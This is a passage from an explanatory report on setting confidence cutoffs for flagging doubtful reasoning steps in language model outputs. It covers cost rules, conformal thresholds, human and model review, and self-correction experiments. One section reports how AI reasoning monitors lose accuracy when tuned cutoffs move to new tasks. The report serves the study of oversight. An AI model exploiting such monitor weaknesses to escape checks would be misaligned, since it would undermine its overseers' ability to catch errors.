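which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points, and a target of 0.4 means a penalty of two thirds of a point. (For a target of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Compared with a correct answer, abstaining costs 1 point and a mistake costs 1/(1 − t), so the ratio K/L is 1 − t, as in the cost rule.

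Kalai and colleagues say the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept confidence targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", as long as the instructions state them. A developer with one application has less reason to choose an arbitrary number, since even a rough estimate of the harm from each kind of error narrows the range.

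The model could also apply the confidence target itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt, so they don't need an outside rule to turn confidence into a decision. It notes that an earlier method of this kind failed to teach models to behave differently for different targets. For flagging steps, keeping the rule in software lets a developer apply a new cutoff to stored ratings when the consequences of mistakes change, without running the model again.

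### The rule applied to 1,000 steps

The table applies each possible cutoff to the earlier example of 1,000 rated steps, 50 of them wrong. In the total cost, each check counts as 1 and each missed error as 20. The last column shows how many checks a missed error must be worth for that cutoff to have the lowest total cost.

| Flag ratings below | Steps flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost | Cheapest if a missed error costs |
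|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | Less than 2.2 checks |
| 40 | 20 | 9 | 41 | 840 | 2.2 to 5 checks |
| 85 | 80 | 21 | 29 | 660 | 5 to 10 checks |
| 95 | 200 | 33 | 17 | 540 | 10 to 25 checks |
| 100 | 500 | 45 | 5 | 600 | 25 to 100 checks |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | More than 100 checks |

With K/L at 0.05, the rule gives a cutoff of 95, which also has the lowest cost in the table. A cutoff of 40 costs 300 more because it misses 24 more errors. Every cutoff above 30 and up to 80 flags the same 20 steps, so choosing 40 or 75 makes no difference for this model.

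If the ratings were calibrated, a cutoff of 40 would be appropriate when a missed error costs about 1.7 times as much as a check. For the ratings in the table, it is appropriate when a missed error costs 2.2 to 5 times as much as a check, because steps rated 30 are actually correct 55% of the time. If a missed error cost only 1.7 times as much, flagging those steps would lose money.

A cutoff can be too high even when the average precision of the flags is above the break-even point. Flagging every step rated below 100 has a precision of 9%, above the break-even 5%, but that average includes the lower-rated steps, which are wrong more often. Raising the cutoff from 95 to 100 adds 300 steps, of which only 4% are wrong, so the extra checks cost 300 and save 240. A developer should compare K/L with the error rate of the steps that a higher cutoff would add.

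That last comparison is uncertain. Flagging the steps rated 95 would be worthwhile if at least 15 of the 300 were wrong. In the table, 12 were, and a difference of three errors could easily be due to chance. Choosing wrongly between cutoffs of 95 and 100 does little harm, but the gap between cutoffs of 40 and 95 is too large for a few errors to reverse.

The example also shows why the Brier score is a poor guide to how well ratings work at a single threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward by averaging over thresholds between 0 and 1. Weighting every threshold equally gives a correctness reward with a Brier penalty, which RLCR also uses. The Brier score therefore averages performance over all possible cost ratios, most of which are irrelevant to a given system. Replacing the ratings in the table with a constant 95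 makes the Brier score only slightly worse, but it raises the lowest possible cost from 540 to 1,000 at the cost ratio used here.

### Where a cutoff of 40 could come from

The threshold should depend on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms as much as on how likely a step is to be wrong. A cutoff of 40, chosen because it means "probably wrong" with some margin below 50, considers only the likelihood. It would be reasonable if a missed error did little harm, for example if automatic tests will reject a faulty program anyway and the only loss is another run.

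*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) reports results for a threshold of 0.4 but doesn't derive that number. In the study, language models labelled 300 answers from a chatbot about Vietnamese news as true, false or not given. Before labelling each answer, the model generated questions about it, up to a fixed limit, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1 at each step. Software multiplied these ratings and sent the label to a person if the product was below the threshold.

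With up to five steps and a threshold of 0.4, the filter caught over 90% of GPT-4o mini's wrong labels and sent fewer than 30% of all labels for review. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the same threshold sent about 45% of labels for review and caught about 60% of the wrong ones, compared with the roughly 45% that reviewing the same number of labels at random would have caught.

The precision of the flags probably differed even more. The published accuracies for up to three steps imply that GPT-4o mini labelled about 81% of the answers correctly and Gemini about 91%. If those rates held for five steps, more than half of GPT-4o mini's flags were on wrong labels, compared with about one in eight of Gemini's.

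Dang and colleagues chose the threshold manually. They say this limits its use with other models and subjects, and that a small validation set could replace the manual choice. Their result is evidence that 0.4 can work for one judge on one task. It doesn't justify flagging single steps rated below 40, because the filter multiplied ratings together to assess a whole judgment.

A fixed cutoff can also come from an earlier paper. *Believe Your Model* (2026) uses an entropy threshold of 0.672 from previous work to decide where to check a model's confidence. Splitting the reasoning at every token above that threshold made the steps too short, so the researchers added a minimum step length of 200. A borrowed threshold may need a similar adjustment whenever the model or the purpose changes.

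### Cutoffs on multiplied ratings

The product of a solution's step ratings falls as the solution gets longer. If all k steps have the same rating, a cutoff of 0.4 on the product is equivalent to a cutoff on each step of

0.4^(1/k)

| Steps | Equivalent rating per step |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 10 | 91 |
| 20 | 96 |
| 50 | 98 |
| 95 | 99 |

For a ten-step solution, a cutoff of 40 on the product is as strict as requiring a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) of about 91 per step. This is far stricter than flagging single steps below 40.

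The same formula affects the results of Dang and colleagues. They found that allowing more reasoning steps increased the share of labels sent for review, and they attributed this to the model becoming more cautious. But multiplying the ratings could produce the same increase even if the model were no more cautious. If the model rates every step 0.85, the product is 0.44 after five steps and 0.38 after six, so adding the sixth step would be enough to trigger a review.

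In a long solution, the product of the ratings will eventually fall below the cutoff even if every step is correct. The product drops below 0.4 at step 18 if the model rates every step 95, and at step 92 if it rates every step 99. The step that triggers the flag therefore isn't necessarily doubtful, even if the solution as a whole probably contains an error.

The product of the step ratings is therefore suited to decisions about a whole solution, where K is the cost of checking all of it and L is the cost of using a faulty one. The developer can apply the cost rule after recalibrating the product against the share of solutions without errors. To find the faulty step, software should use the separate step ratings.

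Taking the geometric mean of the ratings removes the effect of length, but like other averages, it can hide a weak step. Nine ratings of 98 and one of 30 have a geometric mean of 87, about the same as ten ratings of 87.

### Choosing a threshold without estimating costs

The table lists the main alternatives to the cost rule.

| Method | What the developer chooses | What the method provides | Main assumption |
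|---|---|---|---|
| Review budget | Share of steps to check | A predictable workload | The ratings keep the same distribution |
| Target recall | Share of errors to catch | Recall near the target | The labelled errors are numerous and typical |
| F1 or Youden's J | Which score to maximize | The best score on the labelled data | The costs implied by the score are acceptable |
| Accuracy limit | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy | A loss probably within the limit | New cases resemble the labelled ones |
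| Conformal threshold | Share of outputs that may contain an unflagged error | That share or less, on average | New cases and labelled cases are exchangeable |

#### A review budget

A team that can check 5% of steps can set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the model's ratings, which requires no labels. Liu, Lu and colleagues use a percentile in *AdaptiveStep* to divide reasoning into steps. They sample solutions from a model, collect the probability of every token, and set the threshold so that 2% of tokens fall below it. They chose 2% by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of slow, deliberate thinking, not by estimating costs. In their worked example, the threshold is a probability of 55.7%, but the same 2% would give a different value for another model or subject.

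Percentiles work less well for written ratings than for token probabilities, because many steps get the same written rating. In the 1,000-step example, a budget of 50 checks covers the 20 steps rated 30 and 30 of the 60 steps rated 80. Software has to pick those 30 at random or use a second signal, such as the lowest token probability. A random choice would catch 15 errors on average.

A budget also implies how many checks it is worth doing to catch one error. Stopping among steps that are wrong 20% of the time makes sense if catching an error is worth about five checks. If it is worth 20, another 150 checks would catch 18 more errors, for a net gain equivalent to 210 checks. The team could use this figure to argue for a larger budget.

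*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) shows that written ratings can leave few distinct cutoffs to choose from. When Qwen3-32B labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, from 0.60 to 0.98, so a cutoff of 0.4 would have rejected nothing. More than half of its ratings were exactly 0.95.

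In a study of labels for sentences, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required the next available cutoff, which rejected 39.7%. When the researchers weighted the digits of each rating by their token probabilities, the ratings took 630 different values, and rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%. Ratings of reasoning steps can also cluster at certain values, which limits the available cutoffs.

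#### A target recall

A developer who wants to catch 90% of errors can choose the lowest cutoff that does so on labelled data. In the 1,000-step example, that means flagging every step rated below 100, which is half of all steps. The method doesn't account for the effort of checking flagged steps, so it suits cases where a rule or contract sets the required recall.

The number of *wrong* steps in the sample limits how precisely a developer can estimate recall. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true recall when the flags catch 90% of the wrong steps in the sample.

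| Wrong steps in the sample | Interval for recall | Steps to label if 5% are wrong | Steps to label if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

These intervals assume that errors are independent, but errors in the same solution are often related, which makes the true intervals wider. Choosing the cutoff and measuring its recall on the same steps makes the recall look too high.

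Labelling only the flagged steps measures precision but not recall, because the missed errors are among the unlabelled steps. Labelling a small sample of high-rated steps as well gives an unreliable estimate of how many errors were missed. In the example, 5 of the 500 steps rated 100 are wrong. A random sample of 50 of those 500 steps has a 59% chance of containing no errors, and the developer might then conclude that a rating of 100 is always safe. If the sample contains one error, the developer would estimate that there are ten among the 500 steps, twice the true number.

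#### F1 and Youden's J

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and Youden's J subtracts the share of correct steps flagged from the share of wrong steps flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

J = recall − (correct steps flagged / all correct steps)

| Flag ratings below | F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 85 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 95 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
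| 100 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

F1 is highest at a cutoff of 85, and J is highest at 95. Both measures imply a tradeoff between missed errors and checks, although neither formula includes one explicitly. Flagging another group of steps raises J only if the group's error rate is higher than the overall error rate, which is 5% here. Maximizing J therefore assumes that missing an error is as bad as doing 20 checks. The result agrees with the cost table only because the example uses the same ratio. If 1% of all steps were wrong, maximizing J would assume that missing an error is as bad as doing 100 checks, even if the actual harm were unchanged.

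Flagging another group of steps raises F1 only if the group's error rate is more than half the current F1. At the best cutoff, that minimum error rate is about 16%, which amounts to treating a missed error as about six times as bad as having to check a step. This ratio would change with a more accurate rater, because F1 would be higher. A developer who has even a rough idea of how bad a missed error is relative to a check should use that to set the threshold instead of F1.

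Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues object to F1 because it ignores correct items that a system leaves unflagged. They instead multiply the share of incorrect items flagged by the share of correct items left unflagged. This measure also favours a cutoff of 95 in the example. In their experiments, GPT-5.2 read another model's reasoning and scored it from 0 to 100, and they tuned the cutoff on a small validation set.

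Those cutoffs often transferred badly. In one task, the monitor had to predict whether a model working on maths puzzles was about to stop reasoning, which it was in half of the cases. Without examples in its prompt, the monitor predicted a stop in 76% of cases with a cutoff tuned on maths, and in 93% with one tuned on chemistry questions. In another task, a probe could still rank cases slightly better than chance on a new subject (AUROC 0.6), but its score at the tuned cutoff was close to zero. The same risk applies to any tuned cutoff, although neither of these tasks involved finding errors.

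#### A limit on lost accuracy

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues set a limit on lost accuracy instead of assigning a penalty to each error. Their first judge, JEV, is a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no text. If its highest probability is below a threshold, the case goes to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model. They aim to use GPT-6 Astra as little as possible while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy.

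To choose the threshold, the researchers run both judges on labelled cases. For each case, they record d, which is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule accepts a threshold if the average of d is at least −0.02. A more cautious rule requires

average d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of cases. The left side is a lower confidence bound, so the rule allows for bad luck in a small sample.

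In repeated simulations, thresholds chosen by the simple rule lost more than two points of accuracy 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels the researchers used. With about 100 labels, the cautious rule reduced that rate to about 5%. Choosing separate thresholds for the two types of task in the simulation reduced it to 0.6%.

The system needed very different thresholds for different tasks to stay within half a point of GPT-6. It could accept every verdict on ordinary comparisons of answers, but it needed a threshold of 0.8 for checking answers against evidence and 0.99 for comparisons of difficult mathematics, code and reasoning. At 0.99, it passed 90% of cases to GPT-6.

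Li and colleagues then tested the cautious rule live on two new workloads, with 100 labelled pairs of answers for each. The rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and the system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on 570 further pairs at about three quarters of the price. This is good evidence for using local labels and a lower confidence bound. It doesn't suggest that 100 labelled *steps* are enough, because JEV was wrong on about a quarter of these pairs, while a set of 100 steps might contain only a few errors.

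For step flags, a developer could have the system check only the flagged steps of each solution, then check every step, and compare the results. The unit would be the solution, and d would record whether the final answer is right.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a stated error rate, without assuming that the ratings are calibrated. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a model's output into claims, score each one, and remove those that score below a threshold set this way. A flagging system could send these claims for checking instead.

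For steps, the calculation works as follows.

1. In each of n labelled solutions, find the highest rating of any wrong step. Record 0 if every step is right.

2. Choose α, the share of solutions that may contain an unflagged error.

3. Sort the n recorded values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Flag every step with that rating or a lower one.

Suppose the recorded values for nine solutions are 0, 0, 0, 0, 30, 80, 80, 90 and 95. For an α of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the system uses the eighth value and flags every step rated 90 or lower. For 10%, it uses the ninth value and flags every step rated 95 or lower. An α below 10% requires more than nine labelled solutions, and an α of 1% requires at least 99.

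The threshold guarantees that a new solution has at least a 1 − α chance of containing no unflagged error. This requires the new solution and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They are exchangeable if, for example, they are all drawn at random from the same source. Changing the model, prompt or type of problem can break this assumption.

The guarantee is also an average over all solutions and all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so a system can meet it by doing well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. Error-free solutions count as successes too, so meeting the guarantee doesn't mean catching a certain share of errors. In the example, four of the nine solutions have no errors, so an α of 60% would require no flags.

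Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's outputs for 50 inputs from each of three datasets. On average, the results closely matched the target. When they calibrated on half of the inputs and tested on the other half, individual results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of this variation comes from testing on only 25 outputs.

The best score on these datasets counted how often a claim appeared in five other sampled outputs. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct outputs by about 15 percentage points. But the guarantee holds even for useless scores, since the method can always remove more claims. If wrong steps often have ratings of 95 to 100, as in Theron's experiment, the threshold will be so high that the system flags nearly everything.

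#### Steps that depend on each other

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering claims one by one doesn't suit reasoning. In the paper's example, a model solves a problem about points on a line. Filtering claim by claim removes the false steps but also step 2, a correct step that step 3 uses. Every remaining step is true, but a reader can no longer follow the argument.

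Each step that is kept must follow from the earlier kept steps, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) summarizes the filter, which keeps the steps whose risk score is at or below the threshold, then removes any step that depends on a missing one. The conformal calculation then sets the threshold for these connected sets of steps.

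On problems from two datasets, Rubin-Toles and colleagues achieved 90% factuality under this stricter definition and kept at least 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph didn't meet the stricter target. The method relies on the graph being correct, but they couldn't guarantee that because a language model generated it.

A flagging system can use the dependency graph to keep steps that a filter would have to remove. If steps 3 and 4 depend on step 2 and only step 2 has a low rating, the filter has to remove all three. A flagging system can send step 2 for checking and treat steps 3 and 4 as provisional until the result comes back. If step 2 is right, steps 3 and 4 don't need separate checks.

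*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) sets a threshold on the combined score of an output's claims and samples from the outputs that satisfy it, instead of filtering finished text. The paper reports more useful outputs than filtering afterwards, especially when claims depend strongly on each other. The method suits a system that must produce a complete answer without a reviewer, but it doesn't give a reviewer a list of doubtful steps.

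### A procedure for setting the threshold

1. Estimate the cost of a check and of a missed error as ranges. If a check takes 2 to 4 minutes and a missed error costs 30 to 60, K/L is between 0.03 and 0.13. The cutoff on calibrated ratings is then between 87 and 97, and 40 is already out of the question.

2. Label whole solutions until the sample contains at least 50 wrong steps, and preferably 200. Confirm that the ratings separate wrong steps from correct ones at the same position. If they don't, no threshold will help.

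3. Divide the labelled problems into two parts. On the first part, list every rating the model used, with the number of steps and errors at each. Calculate the total cost of each possible cutoff, including no flags and flagging everything.

4. Choose the cheapest cutoff. If two have similar costs, prefer the higher one when a missed error is hard to undo and the lower one when reviewers are short of time. Write the rule in full, for example "flag correctness ratings below 95", so that nobody reverses it.

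5. Test this cutoff on the second part without adjusting it. Compare its cost with checking the same number of steps at random. Where the application sets a firm limit on errors, use a lower confidence bound or a conformal threshold, and label enough solutions to support it.

6. Once the system is running, label a random sample of unflagged steps at regular intervals. Flagged steps alone can't reveal a rise in missed errors.

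7. Track the share of steps flagged. A cutoff of 95 flags 20% of the steps in the example, so 500 similar steps should produce roughly 80 to 120 flags. A result well outside that range suggests that the ratings or the problems have changed, although related steps within a solution make the normal range somewhat wider.

8. Set the threshold again with new labels after any change to the model version, the prompt, the rating scale, the way software splits the steps, or the type of problem. If only the costs have changed, recalculate the table from step 3 with the existing labels.

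## What to do with a flagged step

The right cutoff depends partly on what the system does with a flagged step. It can send the step to a person or another model, or ask the model that wrote it to reconsider. Each option takes time or compute, and each can do harm if the step was correct. Restarting the whole task, which worked well for web research agents, requires only a final confidence rating, not flags on individual steps.

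| Response | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a person | Minutes per step | The reviewer misses the error, or stops reading unflagged steps |
| Review by another model | Extra calls, often to a stronger model | The reviewer reports errors in sound steps or overlooks a missing premise |
| Rethinking by the same model | A longer or repeated solution | The model repeats its mistake or abandons correct work |

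### Review by a person

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed 18 people as they checked AI-written texts for factual errors. Each person could make five checks per text. One interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed the most doubtful passages in order and explained what might be wrong with each. Both used the same scoring model, which relied on signals recorded during generation rather than on stated ratings.

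After choosing how to check a passage, people took an average of 3.5 minutes to reach a verdict with the sentence labels and 2.7 minutes with U-Lens. Of their five checks, they used an average of 1.75 on correct text with the labels and 0.13 with U-Lens. A reviewer of reasoning steps will probably also work faster when told what specifically might be wrong than when given only a number.

With U-Lens, nearly all the checked passages contained an error, but only 72.5% of people's verdicts were right, so they must have missed about a quarter of the errors. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a check, this detection rate lowers the best cutoff from 95 to about 93. The participants were 18 to 26 years old and mostly unfamiliar with the topics, so experts might do better.

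In interviews before the experiment, one person suggested first showing passages with confidence "maybe below 30 or 40". That is a preference about what to read first, so it can't be used to judge whether the remaining text is safe to skip.

Several people in the experiment worried that they were neglecting unmarked text, and one said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring the uncertainty of short passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. The risk is greatest for confident errors, which get no highlight. An interface for reviewing steps should label unflagged steps "not checked" rather than mark them in green.

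Step ratings can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a diagram that split each answer into arguments, each with an uncertainty percentage taken from the model's own statements. Another group saw the same answers without uncertainty information.

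| | No uncertainty shown | Uncertainty for each argument |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.6% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. People who saw the diagram searched more often when the AI was wrong, so the percentages may have guided them a little, but they checked less overall and got no more answers right. The diagram itself may have caused some of the change. The interface also didn't flag anything or require a verdict on any argument, so the result is a reason for caution about displaying ratings but doesn't show whether a review queue would work.

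The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people can check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time in ordinary chain-of-thought text and 85.2% in an interactive graph. It makes sense to show a reviewer the earlier steps that a flagged step depends on.

Some flagged items have no clear verdict. In the chatbot study by Dang and colleagues, a chatbot was asked what type of coins a treasure contained and answered "silver coins". The reference answer also gave the coins' number, their dates and the kings they showed. The judge model gave low confidence ratings to its checks of the missing details, and the human annotators disagreed about whether the answer was complete. A review team needs a rule for such cases, or its members will settle them differently.

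### Review by another model

A second model is cheaper than a person but raises many false alarms when it checks every step. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of finding wrong sentences in 13 long solutions, in which people had labelled 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no question about each sentence | 0.43 | 0.66 |
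| GPT-5 with a prompt adapted from checking whole sections | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ReasonDiag, which adds web searches and a logic solver | 0.31 | 0.80 |

The first two rows use the same model, so most of the difference between a usable checker and a useless one came from the wording of the request. ReasonDiag found more errors partly because it was designed to flag steps readily. It flags a claim when web sources conflict or are missing, and its logic solver rejects any step that leaves an assumption unstated. Most of its flags were false alarms, and Chen and colleagues conclude that people need to verify the flags.

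The labels counted errors even when the model corrected them later in the solution. One person using ReasonDiag noticed several such corrections in a subtraction problem. A reviewer should therefore check whether a later step fixed the error before acting on a flag in a long solution.

Missing steps are hard for both human and model reviewers to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for flaws in reasoning about images, both had more trouble noticing an omitted premise than an inconsistency or a fabrication. Confidence ratings have the same weakness, because a step that the model never wrote has no rating.

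### Asking the same model to rethink

Rethinking needs no second model or reviewer, but the model may change a right answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise all their answers without outside feedback. The table, calculated from their published results, compares two tasks. One was finding values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. The other was answering difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions.

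| Model | Formulas: wrong answers fixed | Formulas: right answers spoiled | Multiple choice: wrong answers fixed | Multiple choice: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

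Rethinking carried almost no risk when the model could test its answer against explicit conditions. But on the multiple-choice questions, two of the five models changed a much larger share of their right answers to wrong ones than of their wrong answers to right ones.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, reports that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models without extended reasoning. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that didn't exist. The net loss was largest on easy questions, where more of the original answers were right.

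These experiments asked models to revise every answer. Flagging should work better because it focuses the requests on likely errors. For example, step scores based on agreement with correct solutions helped models repair wrong answers. How much better flagging works depends on how a model responds when it is questioned about a wrong step or a correct one.

### Theron's injection experiment

Theron measured both reactions in a second experiment with the same four open models and the same kind of problem. Theron cut each faulty solution off just after the first wrong step, replaced the step and cumulative ratings with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. Two other conditions kept the model's own ratings, and one of them added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error.

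Theron ran every condition with two prompts. One only explained the format. The other also told the model to re-examine the previous steps and fix any error if its cumulative rating was below 50%. For comparison, Theron inserted ratings of 95% and 10% after sound steps at similar positions. Theron generated eight continuations per case, for a total of 21,200 from wrong steps and 6,368 from sound ones.

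The table shows the percentage of continuations from a wrong step that reached the correct answer. The first figure in each cell is without the instruction to re-examine, and the second is with it.

| Inserted after the wrong step | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ratings | 21.4 / 26.2 | 13.4 / 15.5 | 6.6 / 6.9 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| 95% | 21.2 / 23.0 | 10.6 / 16.6 | 4.7 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 3.5 |
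| 50% | 25.9 / 37.2 | 16.1 / 23.9 | 7.8 / 7.5 | 23.0 / 24.0 |
| 10% | 27.5 / 38.0 | 20.8 / 32.5 | 8.4 / 9.4 | 24.5 / 38.5 |
| Own ratings and a sentence reporting an error | 37.0 / 39.1 | 35.2 / 33.6 | 13.3 / 14.2 | 43.0 / 42.5 |

Without the instruction, the correction rate was 3.7 to 22.5 points higher with a rating of 10% than with a rating of 95%. The instruction made the low rating much more effective for every model except Mistral. For the other three, it brought the correction rate within about 4 points of the rate for the sentence that reported an error outright. But even in the best condition, the models failed to recover from most of their mistakes.

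A low rating also did harm when the step was sound. Replacing 95% with 10% lowered the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 18.1 points without the instruction. With it, the loss for Llama reached 22.8 points, from 76.2% to 53.4%. In about 92% of these continuations, Llama wrote words that suggested it was reconsidering, although it had made no mistake. The sentence reporting an error led to more corrections than a low rating did, but Theron didn't test it after sound steps, so the harm it does after a false alarm is unknown.

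### Break-even precision

Whether these reactions help overall depends on the precision of the flags, π. Let G be the gain from expressing doubt at a wrong step, and H the loss from expressing it at a sound one. The average change per flag is

π × G − (1 − π) × H

which is positive when

π > H / (G + H)

The right-hand side is the break-even precision. For Llama without the instruction, G is 10.2 points and H is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. If fewer than 56% of the flags are on wrong steps, Llama would do better without them.

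In the next table, the first figure in each cell is again without the instruction. Theron calculated the break-even values from unrounded results.

| Model | Gain at wrong steps (points) | Loss at sound steps (points) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 / 15.0 | 3.5 / 5.8 | 35.8% / 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 / 15.9 | 13.0 / 22.8 | 56.0% / 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7 / 2.5 | 7.6 / 11.0 | 67.3% / 81.4% |
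| Phi-4 | 22.5 / 35.0 | 18.1 / 9.1 | 44.6% / 20.5% |

The break-even precision ranges from 20.5% to 81.4%, and the instruction lowers it for two models and raises it for the other two. The lowest value is the least certain because it comes from only 25 wrong steps and 18 sound ones, and the loss at sound steps was not statistically significant.

These values may be too favourable to flagging, because Theron compared 10% with an inserted 95% rather than with the model's own rating. With its own ratings, Llama recovered from 13.4% of its errors, so a real system would gain 7.4 points instead of 10.2. If the loss at sound steps stayed the same, the break-even precision would rise to 64%.

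The same formula works for whole answers. In the experiment by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 20% of its wrong multiple-choice answers and changed 38% of its right ones to wrong ones, which gives a break-even of about 66%. It had originally answered 65% of the questions wrong, so asking it to rethink all of them made almost no difference. For DeepSeek V3.1 on the logical formulas, the break-even was below 1%, so it could safely rethink every answer.

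#### Why a low cutoff can be right for rethinking

In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, 45% of the steps rated 30 are wrong, compared with 20% of those rated 80 and 10% of those rated 90. Qwen without the instruction has a break-even precision of 36%, so only the steps rated 30 are worth rethinking automatically, and a cutoff of 40 selects exactly those steps. Llama's break-even precision is 56%, so none of the steps are worth rethinking automatically.

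For the same steps, the cost rule gave a cutoff of 95 when a missed error was counted as 20 times as bad as a human check. The two results are compatible because a careful reviewer loses only a few minutes on a sound step, whereas a model that rethinks one may no longer reach the solution. A system can therefore use two cutoffs, automatically rethinking steps rated below 40 and sending those rated below 95 to a human reviewer. If a person will check the step anyway, the rethought version should be offered as a suggestion and shouldn't overwrite the original.

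The benefit can be small even past the break-even point. With Qwen's figures and one flag per solution, doubting all 20 steps rated 30 (9 wrong and 11 sound) would gain 9 × 0.063 − 11 × 0.035 = 0.18 correct solutions. With the instruction, the gain would be about 0.7. With Llama's figures, the same flags would lose about half a correct solution.

Having a second model check the flagged steps can raise precision before any rethinking starts. As a judge in *Reasoning Jury*, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5% of wrong steps and about 10% of correct ones. If it did equally well on the 20 steps rated 30, it would flag about 5.6 of the 9 wrong steps and 1.1 of the 11 correct ones. Precision would be about 84%, above every break-even value in Theron's table, but the judge would miss more than three of the wrong steps. The real precision could be lower if the same steps mislead both models.

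Theron's models couldn't have supplied useful flags themselves, because their ratings barely distinguished wrong steps from sound ones. A team can measure its own model's break-even precision by repeating the experiment on labelled steps, both sound and wrong, using the exact message its system will send.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to interrupt a sound solution. If it flags 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, a solution with five sound steps has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing without a flag. With 95 sound steps, the chance is less than 1%.

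Theron treats the 23% chance of a false alarm in the five-step case as a 23% loss of correct solutions. This overstates the damage, because most correct solutions stay correct after a false alarm. If a single false alarm lowers Llama's score by 13.0 points, a 23% chance of one lowers it by about 3 points on average. The loss could be much larger in long solutions, where several false alarms are likely.

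This is another reason to keep the cutoff low for automatic rethinking. In the 1,000-step example, a cutoff of 40 flags 1.2% of the sound steps, so five sound steps in a row all pass unflagged 94% of the time. A cutoff of 95 flags 17.6% of them, which lowers that chance to 38%. A developer can also limit the damage by allowing one rethink per solution, or by waiting until the solution is finished and sending the model back to its lowest-rated step.

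### Whether models act on their stated confidence

It would be simpler to tell the model the cutoff and let it decide when to stop or rethink. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar decision, whether to answer a question, with ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They penalized wrong answers by 0.1 to 100 points, using scoring similar to the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed. With a penalty of 10, for example, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure.

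The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so they weren't raising their ratings to justify answering. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding had a negligible effect.

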